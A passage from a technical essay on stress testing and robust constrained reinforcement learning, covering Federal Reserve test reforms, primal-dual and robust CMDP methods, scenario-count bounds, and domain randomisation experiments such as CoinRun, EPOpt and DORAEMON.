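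*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the board adopted the changes by six votes to one on 30 September 2026. Barr dissented again. The final rules are largely similar to the proposals, according to *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste*, a Brazilian news report from TNOnline. The public will comment on the scenarios every year. Banks with large trading operations will face two market shocks instead of one, and the shock that costs a bank more will count. From 2028 the Federal Reserve will average each bank's results over two years. It expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially altering the total.

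Nobody yet knows whether banks will optimise against the published test. For the 2026 test, the Federal Reserve (2026) used scenarios substantially similar to those it had published the previous October, and it reported in June that all 32 banks stayed above their minimums. This result is weak evidence on the question, because the Federal Reserve had already decided that the results would not affect capital requirements, so the banks had little to gain from preparing.

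Later results will be hard to interpret too, because the models changed along with the disclosure. Barr calculated that three of the revised loss models would have raised projected capital by about $115 billion in earlier tests, though the Federal Reserve expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of this. If banks do better in 2027, the reason could be safer portfolios, better preparation for the test or more lenient models.

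The hedges are still good evidence that optimisation against a test can happen, even under a less open regime, but they are one participant's example and do not show how common the practice was. Barr preferred to separate the test from the capital requirement, run several scenarios, and make up the lost capital through fixed rules, though he concedes that such rules would fit each bank's particular risks less closely. A designer of simulated worlds could instead publish the range of conditions that a policy must handle and keep the specific test scenarios secret. People could then criticise the range without being able to train on the scenarios.

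### The case for testing anyway

Varied training cannot replace a stress test, because the training scenarios may all contain the same mistake, like the faulty arithmetic in Feldt's landing simulator. A separate team with its own simulator is more likely to find such an error, because it has made different choices. This advantage shrinks if the testers borrow the training team's code or its assumptions about what can go wrong.

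A test can also lead the designer to reject every candidate. Training always returns the best policy it has found by its own measure, even if no candidate is fit for use. If R lost 15 in a crisis, training across calm and crisis years would still return either S or R, and the designer would need a standard outside the training score to see that both were unacceptable.

Domain randomisation doesn't remove the fluctuations in reward late in training, or the need to choose among the policies they produce. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (Khor and Weng, 2025) shows the training record of a walking policy for a humanoid robot. The policy's reward climbed for about 3,000 rounds, dipped, recovered and then fluctuated within a band until round 20,000. Each round in that band offers a slightly different policy with a similar score, and Khor and Weng say that engineers usually choose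 one by trial and error on the real robot.

They propose a more systematic test. For each policy, they record the states it visits in simulation, shift weight, up to a fixed limit, towards the states where it does badly, and calculate its average performance under the new weights. They rank the policies by this pessimistic score, which they found predicted real performance more reliably than the ordinary simulator score. The method needs no new scenarios, but it can only reweight states that the policy has already visited. If a policy's simulation never includes a crisis, the method can't penalise it for failing in one, so it would still rank S above R on calm data.

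The designer also has to decide how many scenarios to hold back. If a policy is trained on every available scenario, none are left to test it. This is a serious problem in markets, because there are few historical crises and each one used in training can no longer be used as a test.

As a compromise, the designer can leave out each crisis in turn, train a policy on the others and test it on the missing one. This uses every crisis for both training and testing, but it tests the training method rather than the final policy. D'Amour and colleagues caution that a stress-test result applies only to the trained model that was tested, because another run of the same method can behave quite differently. If the designer then trains a final policy on all the crises, that policy will not face an unfamiliar crisis until a real one occurs.

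## Constraints that must hold in every scenario

A designer who wants training to yield R instead of S can give crises more weight, but the weight that works depends on payoffs the designer rarely knows in advance. If the designer limits losses instead, the training procedure can find the weight itself. The limit has to apply to each scenario separately, because the average loss over a pack can stay within the limit even when one scenario is ruinous.

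### How training sets the price of a breach

A common method, *primal-dual training*, combines the expected reward J, the expected cost C and the budget d in one number, the *Lagrangian*:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

The *Lagrange multiplier* λ is the price of a unit of cost, and it is never negative. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimate J and C.
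2. Adjust the policy to raise L. The term λd is the same for every policy, so this is ordinary reinforcement learning with each step's reward r replaced by r − λc, where c is the cost of that step.
3. Adjust the price: λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d)), where η is a small step size.

While the policy's cost C exceeds the limit d, the multiplier rises, so the next policy update puts more weight on avoiding cost. Once C is below d, the multiplier falls, though never below zero. If there are several limits, each has its own multiplier.

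### Four ways to read one limit

In the earlier example of S and R, suppose crises occur in 5 per cent of the training years, the cost is the year's loss and the budget is 2. S has a cost of 0 in a calm year and 20 in a crisis, while R never makes a loss. "Losses must not exceed 2" can then mean at least four things.

The loosest reading applies the limit to the average over all training years. The cost of S is then 0.05 × 20 = 1.0, half the budget, so λ stays at its starting value of zero and training yields S, as it did without a limit. A designer who adds a constraint to ordinary domain randomisation and pools the costs of all episodes gets this reading by default.

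A designer can instead set a limit for each scenario, C_i(π) ≤ d_i for every i, with a separate multiplier for each. S exceeds the crisis limit by 18. This approach needs a usable cost estimate for every scenario, but a batch of 100 episodes would contain only about five crises, so the designer may have to run extra crisis episodes just for the estimate.

The third reading limits the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, which is the average cost over the worst share α of scenarios. For S, the worst 5 per cent of years are all crises, so the CVaR at α = 5 per cent is 20. For any larger α it is 0.05 × 20 / α, which gives 10 at 10 per cent and 2 at 50 per cent. Raising α therefore moves the constraint gradually from the worst scenario to the plain average, and S passes once α reaches 50 per cent.

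The strictest reading covers models that nobody has listed. Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, train policies for a *robust CMDP*, in which the limit must hold for every transition model P in a stated set:

maximise the minimum over P of J(π, P), subject to the maximum over P of C(π, P) ≤ d

If the set is a finite pack with one budget, the constraint is the same as a limit in each scenario. In theoretical work, the set more often contains every model within some distance of the nominal one. R passes the other three tests, but it might lose heavily in a crisis slightly different from the one in the pack.

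| Reading of the limit | What must not exceed 2 | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| On average | Mean loss over all years | 1.0, passes | 0, passes |
| In each scenario | Mean loss in crisis years, and separately in calm years | 20 in a crisis, fails | 0, passes |
| In the worst tail | Mean loss over the worst 10% of years | 10, fails | 0, passes |
| In the worst model | Largest expected loss under any model in the set | At least 20, fails | Depends on the set |

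Robust CMDPs usually assume *rectangularity*, which means that the worst model can differ for every state and action. This makes the worst case much easier to calculate, but also more pessimistic. In the heating example, the house could have its worst insulation at seven in the morning and its worst boiler at eight, although no real house changes like that.

### A limit that holds on average and fails one time in ten

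Suppose the designer chooses the second reading and gives the crisis its own limit of 2. The step size η is 0.001, and each policy update immediately finds the better of S and R for the current Lagrange multiplier.

At λ = 0 that is S, so each update raises λ by 0.001 × (20 − 2) = 0.018. Leaving out the budget term, which is the same for both, S scores 8.5 − 20λ and R scores 6.75, so they tie at λ = 0.0875. After five steps λ is 0.090, and training switches to R. R has zero cost in a crisis, so λ then falls by 0.002 a step. Two steps later it is 0.086, and training switches back to S. One step of S raises λ to 0.104, nine steps of R bring it back to 0.086, and the cycle repeats.

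In the long run, S appears one time in ten. A fund that drew its policy at random each year in these proportions would have an expected crisis loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2, exactly on budget, but it would lose 20 in one crisis out of ten. If the designer keeps the policy from the last step of training, there is a one in ten chance that it is S.

A smaller η reduces the swings in λ but not the share of S, which depends on S being over budget by 18 and R being under it by only 2. Training oscillates only if there is no better policy between S and R. A policy that lost exactly 2 in a crisis and averaged more than 6.925 would beat both at the λ where they tie, and training could settle on it. Neural networks can represent many intermediate policies, but a good one may not exist, or training may not find it.

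An expected cost with a positive budget is therefore unsuitable for a limit that must never be broken. One remedy is to set the budget to zero. Losses cannot be negative, so an expected loss of zero rules out any loss in that scenario. In the example, S now adds 0.020 to λ per step, so λ reaches 0.100 after five steps. R leaves λ unchanged, so training stays with R. In a noisy simulator, however, there may be no useful policy with a cost of exactly zero. The other remedy is to check each candidate policy separately, instead of relying on the average over training, and keep only one that passes.

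### One model is worst for the reward, another for the cost

Primal-dual training has a further weakness when a limit must hold across a set of models, because the problem it solves may then have a different value from the one the designer wants to solve. The designer wants to solve the *primal* problem, the maximum over π of the minimum over λ of L. There the policy is chosen first, and λ can then make the penalty for a breach arbitrarily large, so only policies that meet the limit can be optimal. Primal-dual training solves the *dual* problem, the minimum over λ of the maximum over π of L, in which λ is chosen first and the policy is optimised against it. The two problems have the same value when *strong duality* holds, as it does for an ordinary CMDP under mild conditions. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*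 (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) constructs a robust CMDP in which strong duality fails.

Their example has two states and could describe a machine that earns 1 for each step it runs and nothing during maintenance. One action keeps the machine running. The other requests a step of maintenance, but the request fails with an unknown probability p between 0.25 and 0.75. The constraint sets a minimum for the expected discounted time in maintenance. Earnings are lowest at p = 0.25, where most requests succeed, and maintenance time is lowest at p = 0.75, where most fail, so a policy has to prepare for both values of p even though only one can be true.

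With γ = 0.5 and a required maintenance time of 0.1, the formulas in the paper give 1.727 for the primal problem and 1.755 for the dual. The difference can be explained with two extreme policies. One never requests maintenance, earns 2 and guarantees a maintenance time of 0. The other always requests it, earns at least 1.455 and guarantees 0.222. Choosing between them once, at the start of the run, with a 45 per cent probability of the second, gives guaranteed earnings of 1.755 and an expected maintenance time of exactly 0.1. A single policy that randomises at every step can guarantee only 1.727. In an ordinary CMDP there is no gap, because a policy that randomises at every step can always match a random choice made at the start.

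Ma and colleagues point out that other researchers have restored strong duality by allowing the random choice at the start. But this brings back the mixture of S and R, under which the machine would get no maintenance in 55 per cent of runs.

The gap is real but may be small. The paper's example reports a gap of 21/22 for a requirement of 1, but no policy can meet that requirement, because the most any policy can guarantee is 2/9. For a requirement of 1, the formula for the best policy gives an impossible probability of 8 for requesting maintenance. At a requirement of 0.1, which is achievable, the gap is under 2 per cent of earnings. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that a gap does not prove that primal-dual training will fail. The mixtures seem to me a bigger practical problem than the gap.

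### Two algorithms for the robust problem

Ma and colleagues respond with Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), an algorithm that has no multiplier. In each round it estimates the worst-case reward and the worst-case value of every constraint. If the policy breaks a limit by more than a small tolerance, the update improves that constraint and ignores the reward. If all limits hold but the reward is below the best recorded so far, the update improves the reward. Otherwise, the algorithm saves the policy and records its reward as the new best. At the end it returns the best saved policy. In the trading example it could return R but not S, because S breaks the crisis limit by far more than any sensible tolerance.

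The guarantee allows the reward after T rounds to fall short of the best achievable by an amount that shrinks like 1/√T, plus an error proportional to c, the largest difference in transition probabilities between any two models in the set. The tolerance for breaking a limit includes a similar error. More training does not remove the error from c. An earlier version of the paper left it out, and the mistake came to light in a discussion on the public review site.

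The error can be very large. In the full theorem it is 4ℓc/(1 − γ)², where c is the difference between the models and ℓ measures how strongly the states visited depend on the model. Most of the experiments use γ = 0.99, which makes the error 40,000ℓc, while total reward cannot exceed 100 if each step pays at most 1. Even with ℓ = 1, the theorem is uninformative unless c is below 0.0025. According to Ma and colleagues, a rival method by Kitamura and colleagues has no such leftover error but needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds to come within ε of the optimum, instead of 1/ε².

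The experiments are more encouraging, though they used only three random seeds. In a small grid world, a short path to the target ran close to obstacles and a longer one avoided them. RRPO and a non-robust algorithm, CRPO, both trained in a world where every move succeeded, then were tested in one where each move had a 20 per cent chance of slipping. CRPO learned the short path and RRPO the long one. In Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car has to climb a hill, the test raised gravity from 0.0025 to 0.003, and RRPO exceeded the speed threshold much less than CRPO. But according to the appendix, both algorithms found feasible solutions, so this task is weaker evidence that RRPO keeps to a limit that CRPO would break.

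RRPO also depends on a well-chosen uncertainty set. For Mountain Car, the team tried five sizes and picked one by hand. Policies became too cautious when the set was too large and behaved like non-robust ones when it was too small.

*Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens and Nitanda, 2025) keeps the multiplier and adds an adversary. The policy update uses *mirror descent*, which raises the Lagrangian in small steps that keep the new policy close to the old one. The adversary then uses the same kind of update to change the transition model, within the permitted set, to make the Lagrangian as low as possible. Finally, the method updates the multipliers.

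A single adversarial model is chosen for its combined effect on reward and constraint, so it may not be the worst for either. In the maintenance example, running time and maintenance time always add up to 2, so when λ is below 1 the most damaging model is p = 0.25, which is the worst for earnings but the best for maintenance. Under this model, a policy that always requests maintenance appears to guarantee a maintenance time of 0.55, when it actually guarantees only 0.22. Mankowitz and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating separate worst models for the reward and the cost.

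Bossens and Nitanda prove that the error in the robust Lagrangian shrinks like 1/T when gradients are exact. When the algorithm estimates values from samples, the error shrinks like 1/T^(1/3), so halving it takes about eight times as many samples, and this result still assumes exact updates for the adversary. The guarantee on cost applies to the average over training rounds, with each round's cost measured under that round's adversarial model, and the cycle between S and R satisfies a guarantee of this kind.

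Their experiments compare otherwise identical algorithms with and without the adversary. In Cartpole, a cart has to balance a pole, here under a limit on the cart's speed. The score was the return minus a large penalty for any breach, averaged over ten seeds, and the test worlds distorted the dynamics in many directions. Averaging over those worlds would have hidden nearly all of the adversary's benefit, which appeared in the worst one. After 20,000 steps, the version trained on the nominal model averaged 35.5 and the robust version 34.3, but their worst scores were 8.6 and 25.3. After 200,000 steps, the averages were 36.1 and 37.3, and the worst scores were −17.8 and 12.3.

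The second task, managing an inventory, showed no such benefit. After 400,000 steps, the nominal version scored −838.1, one robust variant −838.0 and another −932.5. The returns were all between about 60 and 70, so the negative scores mean every constrained algorithm was still breaking the limit. The results do not show whether a better policy could have met it.

### What earlier controlled tests found

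In 2020, Mankowitz and colleagues tested how a change of environment affects whether a policy meets its constraints, which to their knowledge nobody had examined before. They first trained ordinary constrained policies on ten simulated tasks. The policies met their constraints in the nominal world, but violations grew as the researchers changed the dynamics.

They then trained robust versions on six tasks with a cartpole, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. The policy acted only in the nominal world, but at each step the simulator also calculated what would have happened in three altered worlds, such as one with a longer pole. Training used the lowest estimate of future reward and the highest estimate of future cost. The researchers tested the policies on nine or ten held-out versions of each task.

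With D4PG, one of the two base algorithms, the average breach fell from 0.18 to 0.10 and the return rose from 673 to 734. With DMPO, the other, the average breach fell from 0.19 to 0.10 and the return rose from 599 to 752. Each breach figure has a reported spread of around 0.05, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The remaining breach is also large compared with the limits in the cartpole and walker tasks, which were only 0.115 and 0.1.

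Varying the world to protect performance does not automatically protect a safety limit. In another comparison from the same experiment, the researchers applied the worst case only to the reward, and the average breach fell only from 0.18 to 0.17 with D4PG and did not change with DMPO. When they applied it only to the cost, the breach fell to 0.11 with D4PG and 0.12 with DMPO.

In one walker task, the multiplier behaved much as it does in the example with S. The non-robust policies met the limit in the nominal world, λ quickly fell to zero, and the policies then broke the limit when the thigh length changed. The robust policies stayed within the limit, but by such a wide margin that Mankowitz and colleagues suspected they were too cautious.

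In *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Queeney and Benosman (2023) proposed RAMU, a method that is more cautious than averaging across possible models but less cautious than assuming the worst case. RAMU collects data in a single training world. For each observed change of state, it generates five altered versions by scaling every coordinate of the change up or down by as much as 20 per cent. It then ranks the five by predicted cost and gives more weight to those with higher costs. In the main experiment, the version with the highest predicted cost gets about 46 per cent of the weight and the one with the lowest gets about 6 per cent, whereas a plain average would give each 20 per cent. CVaR is another way to set the weights. The method applies this caution only to uncertainty about the model, and still averages over ordinary chance events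 within each model.

The researchers trained policies on five tasks with five seeds each, then tested them in worlds with altered dynamics. The limit allowed 100 unsafe steps in each 1,000-step episode.

| Training method | Policies within the limit | Average cost, relative to nominal training | Average reward, relative to nominal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal world only | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
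| Domain randomisation of a different parameter from the test | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| RAMU with equal weights | 74% | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| Domain randomisation of the test parameter | 76% | 0.72 | 1.14 |
| RAMU weighted towards the worst | 80% | 0.51 | 1.08 |
| Adversary that sometimes chooses the action | 82% | 0.48 | 1.05 |

The two RAMU rows differ only in their weights, so they give the cleanest comparison between averaging and caution. Caution added 6 percentage points to the share of safe policies and cut costs by about a quarter. The two domain randomisation rows differ by 21 points in that share, depending on whether the designer varied the right parameter. The better one had an advantage because its training worlds were a subset of the test worlds. Choosing what to vary seems to have mattered more here than choosing between averaging and caution.

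Queeney and Benosman prove that their method protects against a family of distributions over models. That family contains only reweighted versions of the designer's original distribution, so the guarantee does not cover models to which the designer gave zero probability. Even the safest method in the table left 18 per cent of policies over the limit.

More recent work tries to learn how much weight to give each disturbance. In *Fuz-RL*, Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026) account for disturbances that can compound, as when a noisy sensor and a slow motor together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. They replace ordinary probabilities with a *fuzzy measure*, in which the weight of two events together can exceed the sum of their separate weights. They prove that, under certain conditions, solving the resulting problem is equivalent to solving a robust CMDP but doesn't require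 searching for the worst model. They added the method to three existing algorithms and report significant improvements in both safety and performance on eight simulated tasks with disturbed observations, actions and dynamics.

The theory may not explain these improvements. In the design that Wan and colleagues describe, the network's separate weights pass through a function that makes them sum to one. The type of fuzzy measure they use then reduces to an ordinary probability measure, with no compounding. Unless the code differs from the description, the method learns a weighted average over disturbances of different sizes, which could still be useful. All of these tests were in simulation, whereas SPiDR, which builds uncertainty about the simulator into the constraint, has also run on real robots.

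### Scenarios in which no policy can meet the limit

As the inventory task shows, sometimes no policy can meet the limit, and each scenario added to a pack makes this more likely. Bossens and Nitanda assume that, for every model in the set, some policy meets the constraints with room to spare. This does not quite rule out the problem, because the policy can differ from model to model. Suppose one version of the heating valve is wired backwards. For each version, some policy keeps the house warm, but no policy that sees only the current temperature can do so with both.

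Primal-dual training behaves badly when no policy can meet a scenario's limit. Suppose the trading pack includes a scenario in which the exchange closes for a month and nobody can sell. R loses 5 in it. A third policy, Q, keeps almost everything in cash, loses 4 in the closure and earns an average of only 1. Suppose also that no policy loses less than 4, and that closures are too rare to affect the averages. If the budget for this scenario is 2, every policy exceeds it, so λ rises at every step. Once λ passes 5.75, after about 1,900 steps, training switches from R to Q. The fund has then given up most of its income to reduce a rare loss from 5 to 4, but it is still over the limit, so λ keeps rising.

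*Resilient constrained learning* relaxes the limit at a price that the designer sets. The budget becomes d + u, where u ≥ 0 is the relaxation, and the goal becomes

maximise J(π) − h(u), subject to C(π) ≤ d + u

where h(u) is the charge for relaxing by u. The training program raises u while λ is greater than the cost of a little more relaxation, h′(u), and lowers it when λ is smaller. If the charge rises steeply enough, λ levels off instead of growing for ever.

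In the closure scenario, R needs a relaxation of 3 and Q needs 2. With h(u) = ku², R scores 6.75 − 9k and Q scores 1 − 4k, so R wins if k is below 1.15. The designer still has to choose k, which is much like choosing a penalty. But a reviewer can see the relaxed budget, 5 instead of 2 in this one scenario, and accept or reject it.

The designer usually doesn't know whether a limit is achievable. A multiplier that keeps climbing is a warning that it may not be, and if each scenario has its own multiplier, the designer can see which scenario is responsible. The designer can then drop the reward and train a policy only to minimise the constrained quantity in that scenario. If that policy meets the limit, the limit is achievable there, though perhaps not together with the other limits. If it fails, either no policy can meet the limit or training did not find one. Further failed runs make the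 first explanation more likely but can't prove it.

Relaxation doesn't suit a limit that must never be broken. If the fund cannot survive a loss of 4, no choice of k helps, and the designer has to change something other than the policy, for example by having the fund hold less of any asset that trades only on that exchange.

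## How many scenarios are enough, and which to train on

A policy that stays within its limit in every scenario of a training pack can still exceed it in a new one. Control engineers have worked out precisely how many scenarios make this unlikely, but their result depends on conditions that a neural network trained on a hand-picked pack does not meet. The designer of such a pack therefore has to rely mostly on experiments.

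### What random sampling guarantees

Calafiore and Campi (2006) gave an early account of the *scenario approach* in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design*. An engineer faces a constraint that should hold in infinitely many versions of the world. The engineer draws N versions at random, independently and from one distribution, and finds the best design that satisfies the constraint in all N. In *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009) give a sufficient number of draws for convex problems:

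N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

Here d is the number of quantities the engineer can adjust, and ε is the share of all versions in which the finished design may still break the constraint. A random sample can be unrepresentative by bad luck, and β is the largest acceptable probability of that. With ε = 0.05, β = 10⁻⁶ and d = 10, the bound gives 953 scenarios. Halving ε doubles the number, and each extra adjustable quantity adds 40. Even lowering β from one in a million to one in ten billion adds fewer than 400 scenarios.

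Campi and colleagues use the method to design a noise-cancelling controller with two adjustable settings. The guaranteed noise level counts as a third unknown, so d = 3, and with ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰ they drew 5,206 versions of the system. Their controller did worse on the nominal system than one designed for that system alone, but it had a guaranteed noise level for at least 99 per cent of versions. The nominal controller exceeded that level in another version they tried. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) applies the same bound to random disturbances and notes that it holds for any distribution.

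Testing a finished policy takes fewer scenarios. If a policy breaks its limit in more than 5 per cent of scenarios, its chance of passing all N random ones is below 0.95^N, which falls below one in a million at N = 270. So 270 random scenarios without a failure support the same claim as the 953. If the designer decides beforehand to tolerate one failure, the test needs 326 scenarios.

The numbers differ because training fits the design to the scenarios. Passing all 270 scenarios is good evidence about a policy that was not trained on them, but weaker evidence about one that was adjusted until it passed. Fitting adds only modestly to the number of scenarios needed, and only because the problem is convex, which means roughly that a blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. In a convex problem, at most d scenarios determine the solution. *Stable and Robust LQR Design via Scenario Approach*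 (2020) traces this limit to Helly's theorem in geometry. Deleting any one of the other scenarios would not change the design, so they work almost like a test set. They are still needed because nobody knows in advance which ten scenarios will determine the design.

Part of the difference is also simplification. The exact condition behind the bound is

Σ (from i = 0 to d − 1) C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β

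where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N. For d = 10 it gives 643 scenarios instead of 953. For d = 1 it gives 270, the same as for a fixed policy.

### Why neither number covers a hand-made pack

Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so any number of scenarios might determine what the network learns, and there is no limit like the ten in the convex example. Even if the formula applied, using the number of weights as d would not help, because a network with a million weights would need about 40 million scenarios.

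A hand-made pack also lacks random sampling. The share ε is defined over a distribution, and a designer who picks twelve winter days has not sampled from one. For the same reason, the figure of 270 is not valid if the designer picks the test scenarios by hand. It is also not valid for scenarios that are not held out. It holds for a neural network, however the designer trained it, if the designer draws 270 fresh scenarios at random from a stated distribution after training.

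Even then, a policy that fails in rare crises can pass the test. Suppose crises come one year in a hundred. Policy S, which loses 20 in a crisis, breaks its limit in only 1 per cent of years, well within an ε of 5 per cent. It also has a 7 per cent chance of passing the test, because 270 random years may contain no crisis. Certifying with the same confidence that a policy breaks its limit in at most 0.1 per cent of years would take about 13,800 scenarios. It usually takes less computation to draw 270 random crises and test on those separately, much as a designer can set a separate limit for crises.

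In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) tested six tasks, including flying a drone in unknown wind. For most tasks, they sampled 600 environments, trained on 300 and kept 300 for verification. With 99 per cent confidence, the policy would fall below its guaranteed performance in at most 2.7 per cent of new environments. This bound would have been about 1.5 per cent if they had known the policy's exact performance in each environment instead of estimating it from sample runs. The share they observed was between 0.2 and 0.5 per cent.

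When scenarios are scarce, setting aside half of them leaves few to train on. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses all of them. The program starts with an initial policy and a pool of random scenarios. It finds the scenario in which the policy violates its limit most severely, moves it into the training set, retrains, and repeats until the policy passes every scenario left in the pool. The fewer scenarios it moves, the stronger the guarantee. This works with any training algorithm, including those for neural networks, but the pool must be an independent random sample. The underlying idea is to judge a solution after finding it instead of fixing N beforehand, which *Scen-Opt* (2026) calls a major turning point in the theory.

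### Counting levels in CoinRun and Procgen

Without a formula for how many scenarios are enough, researchers can measure how performance on new scenarios rises with the number of training scenarios. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) did this for CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply, then tested them on new levels from the same generator. They trained every policy for 256 million steps, ran each case five times, and compared a small three-layer network with a deeper one, IMPALA-CNN.

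| Training levels | New levels solved, small network | New levels solved, deeper network |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.8% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 70.5% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 72.5% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 78.4% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 87.6% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.0% | 98.3% |

After training on 100 levels, both networks solved over 99 per cent of those levels but only two-thirds of new ones. On new levels, the deeper network trained on 2,000 levels did about as well as the small one trained on an unlimited number. The right pack size therefore depends on the network as well as the world.

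The number needed also depends on the task. In a simple maze game, a network with memory solved 99 per cent of its 16,000 training mazes and 87 per cent of new ones, and the gap closed only at around 128,000 training mazes. OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* measured the same gap in 16 games, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Policies overfitted small sets in almost every game, and in some they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap.

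A bigger set of levels can also improve performance on the training levels. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins, the average training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with an unlimited supply. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to the mixture of easy and hard levels, which acts as a curriculum.

These counts are dated because they come from the networks and algorithms of 2019. Algorithms are usually compared using 200 Procgen training levels, or the 500 that *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) gives for hard mode. Such comparisons show which algorithm does best with that many levels, but not how many a newer algorithm would need. A policy could also score 98 per cent on new CoinRun levels while relying on the coin shortcut.

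### Why varied training favours a policy with memory

Domain randomisation usually hides the parameters from the policy, which must control a house without knowing how well it is insulated. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2022) treats the simulator as a set of candidate worlds that includes the real one, and bounds how far a policy trained across the set falls short of the best policy for the real world. The shortfall can be small even without any real data, but this depends heavily on the policy having memory.

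The heating valve that may be wired backwards shows why. Suppose both wirings are equally likely in training, and the controller earns 1 point for each step that moves the temperature the right way. A policy that sees only the current temperature averages half a point per step across the two houses, whatever it does, so over 100 steps it scores 50 points less than a controller that knows the wiring. A policy with memory can turn the valve once, see whether the house warms, and act correctly from then on. Its first turn is wrong in only one of the two houses, so it loses half a point on average.

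Training across M equally likely candidate worlds aims to minimise the policy's average shortfall. No shortfall can be negative, so the shortfall in the real world is at most M times the average. For the two houses, that limit is one point, whether the day has 100 steps or 10,000, because a policy with memory loses reward only once, when it finds out which world it is in, while a policy without memory loses reward at every step.

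This reasoning holds only if the real world is among the candidates and early mistakes are reversible. If a fund recognises a crisis only after it has lost its capital, remembering the crisis doesn't help. The factor of M also makes the guarantee weak for a large set, and the published bound grows even faster than M.

A real robot arm shows the same behaviour. In *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023) trained a policy to push a box with an unknown centre of mass, giving the policy a short history of states and actions. After a slight touch revealed where the weight lay, the arm promptly repositioned its gripper accordingly.

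Memory helps less with a parameter that the policy cannot discover in time. *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (Xie, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that must insert a peg of unknown size into one of two boxes, the nearer of which takes only small pegs. The robot can learn the strength of its motors within a few movements, but not the size of the peg, so it should adapt to the motors and be cautious about the peg. The paper's algorithm narrows the range of possible worlds as evidence comes in and acts cautiously over those that remain. On simulated control tasks, it improved worst-case performance over methods that only adapt or are only cautious.

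### Which scenarios get the weight

Uniform sampling is the simplest choice. The program draws each scenario with equal probability, runs an episode and updates the policy on everything it has collected. When crises occur in 5 per cent of years, which is less than the 12 per cent R needs, uniform sampling yields S.

EPOpt (Rajeswaran et al., 2016) draws a batch of scenarios, runs one episode in each, ranks the episodes by return, and updates the policy using only the fraction α with the lowest returns. This is CVaR again, applied to the reward instead of the cost. With α at 10 per cent, half of the episodes the policy learns from are crises, and training yields R, as it does for any α below about 42 per cent.

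But at 10 per cent the program discards nine in ten episodes, and a batch of 20 has a 36 per cent chance of containing no crisis. Ranking single episodes also makes it hard to tell a bad scenario from bad luck. Xie and colleagues instead rank scenarios by a learned estimate of their expected return, which should reduce the effect of luck.

*Prioritized Level Replay*, which Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel introduced in 2021, favours levels from which the policy seems to have most left to learn:

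1. With some probability, play a new level. Otherwise replay an old one.
2. After the episode, score the level by how far the rewards differed from the program's predictions.
3. Rank the levels by their latest scores and replay the higher-ranked ones more often.
4. Reserve a small share of replays for levels the policy has not played for a long time, because their scores may be out of date.

If replay probability is proportional to one over the rank, the top-ranked level in a pack of twelve gets 32 per cent of the replays instead of an equal share of 8.3 per cent. But the score measures surprise, and a harmful scenario need not be surprising. Once the program correctly predicts that S will lose 20 in a crisis, the crisis gets a low score. A designer who cares about a loss limit would need to add breaches of that limit to the score.

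Tiboni and colleagues' algorithm, DORAEMON, changes the distribution itself. It starts narrow and widens for as long as the policy keeps succeeding:

1. Draw K sets of parameters from the current distribution, run an episode with each, and update the policy with any reinforcement learning algorithm.
2. Mark each episode as a success or a failure by a rule the designer has set.
3. Estimate the success rate under a slightly different distribution by reweighting the same K episodes. An episode whose parameters would be twice as likely under the new distribution counts twice.
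4. Among distributions close to the current one, move to the widest whose estimated success rate is at least α. Width here means entropy, which is highest when all values are equally likely.
5. If the success rate has fallen below α, first move to the nearby distribution with the highest estimated success rate. Widen again only if that restores it to α.

Here α is a success rate, and the team set it at 0.5. For the box-pushing task they randomised 17 parameters, trained ten policies with each method and ran 30 trials per method on the real arm. A trial succeeded if the box ended within 3 centimetres of the target.

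| Training distribution | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal world only | 15.1% | 13.3% |
| Fixed, full width from the start | 0.02% | 0% |
| AutoDR, which widens when the policy copes at the edges | 30.5% | 26.7% |
| LSDR, which adapts towards a reference range | 37.8% | 46.7% |
| DORAEMON | 66.6% | 60.0% |

On the real arm, DORAEMON beat LSDR by four trials in 30, which could be chance. The fixed distribution failed much more clearly. Policies trained on it learned nothing useful, even in simulation, so full variation from the first episode did worse than no variation. DORAEMON also beat the fixed distribution on all six other simulated tasks, including those where its own distribution eventually became as wide, which suggests that gradual widening itself helps.

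An α of 0.5 is a training setting and would make a poor safety standard, because it allows the policy to fail in half its training episodes. Performance declined late in training on two of the simulated tasks, probably because the distribution had reached parameters that were too hard or impossible for any policy. The team therefore kept the best policy from the run.

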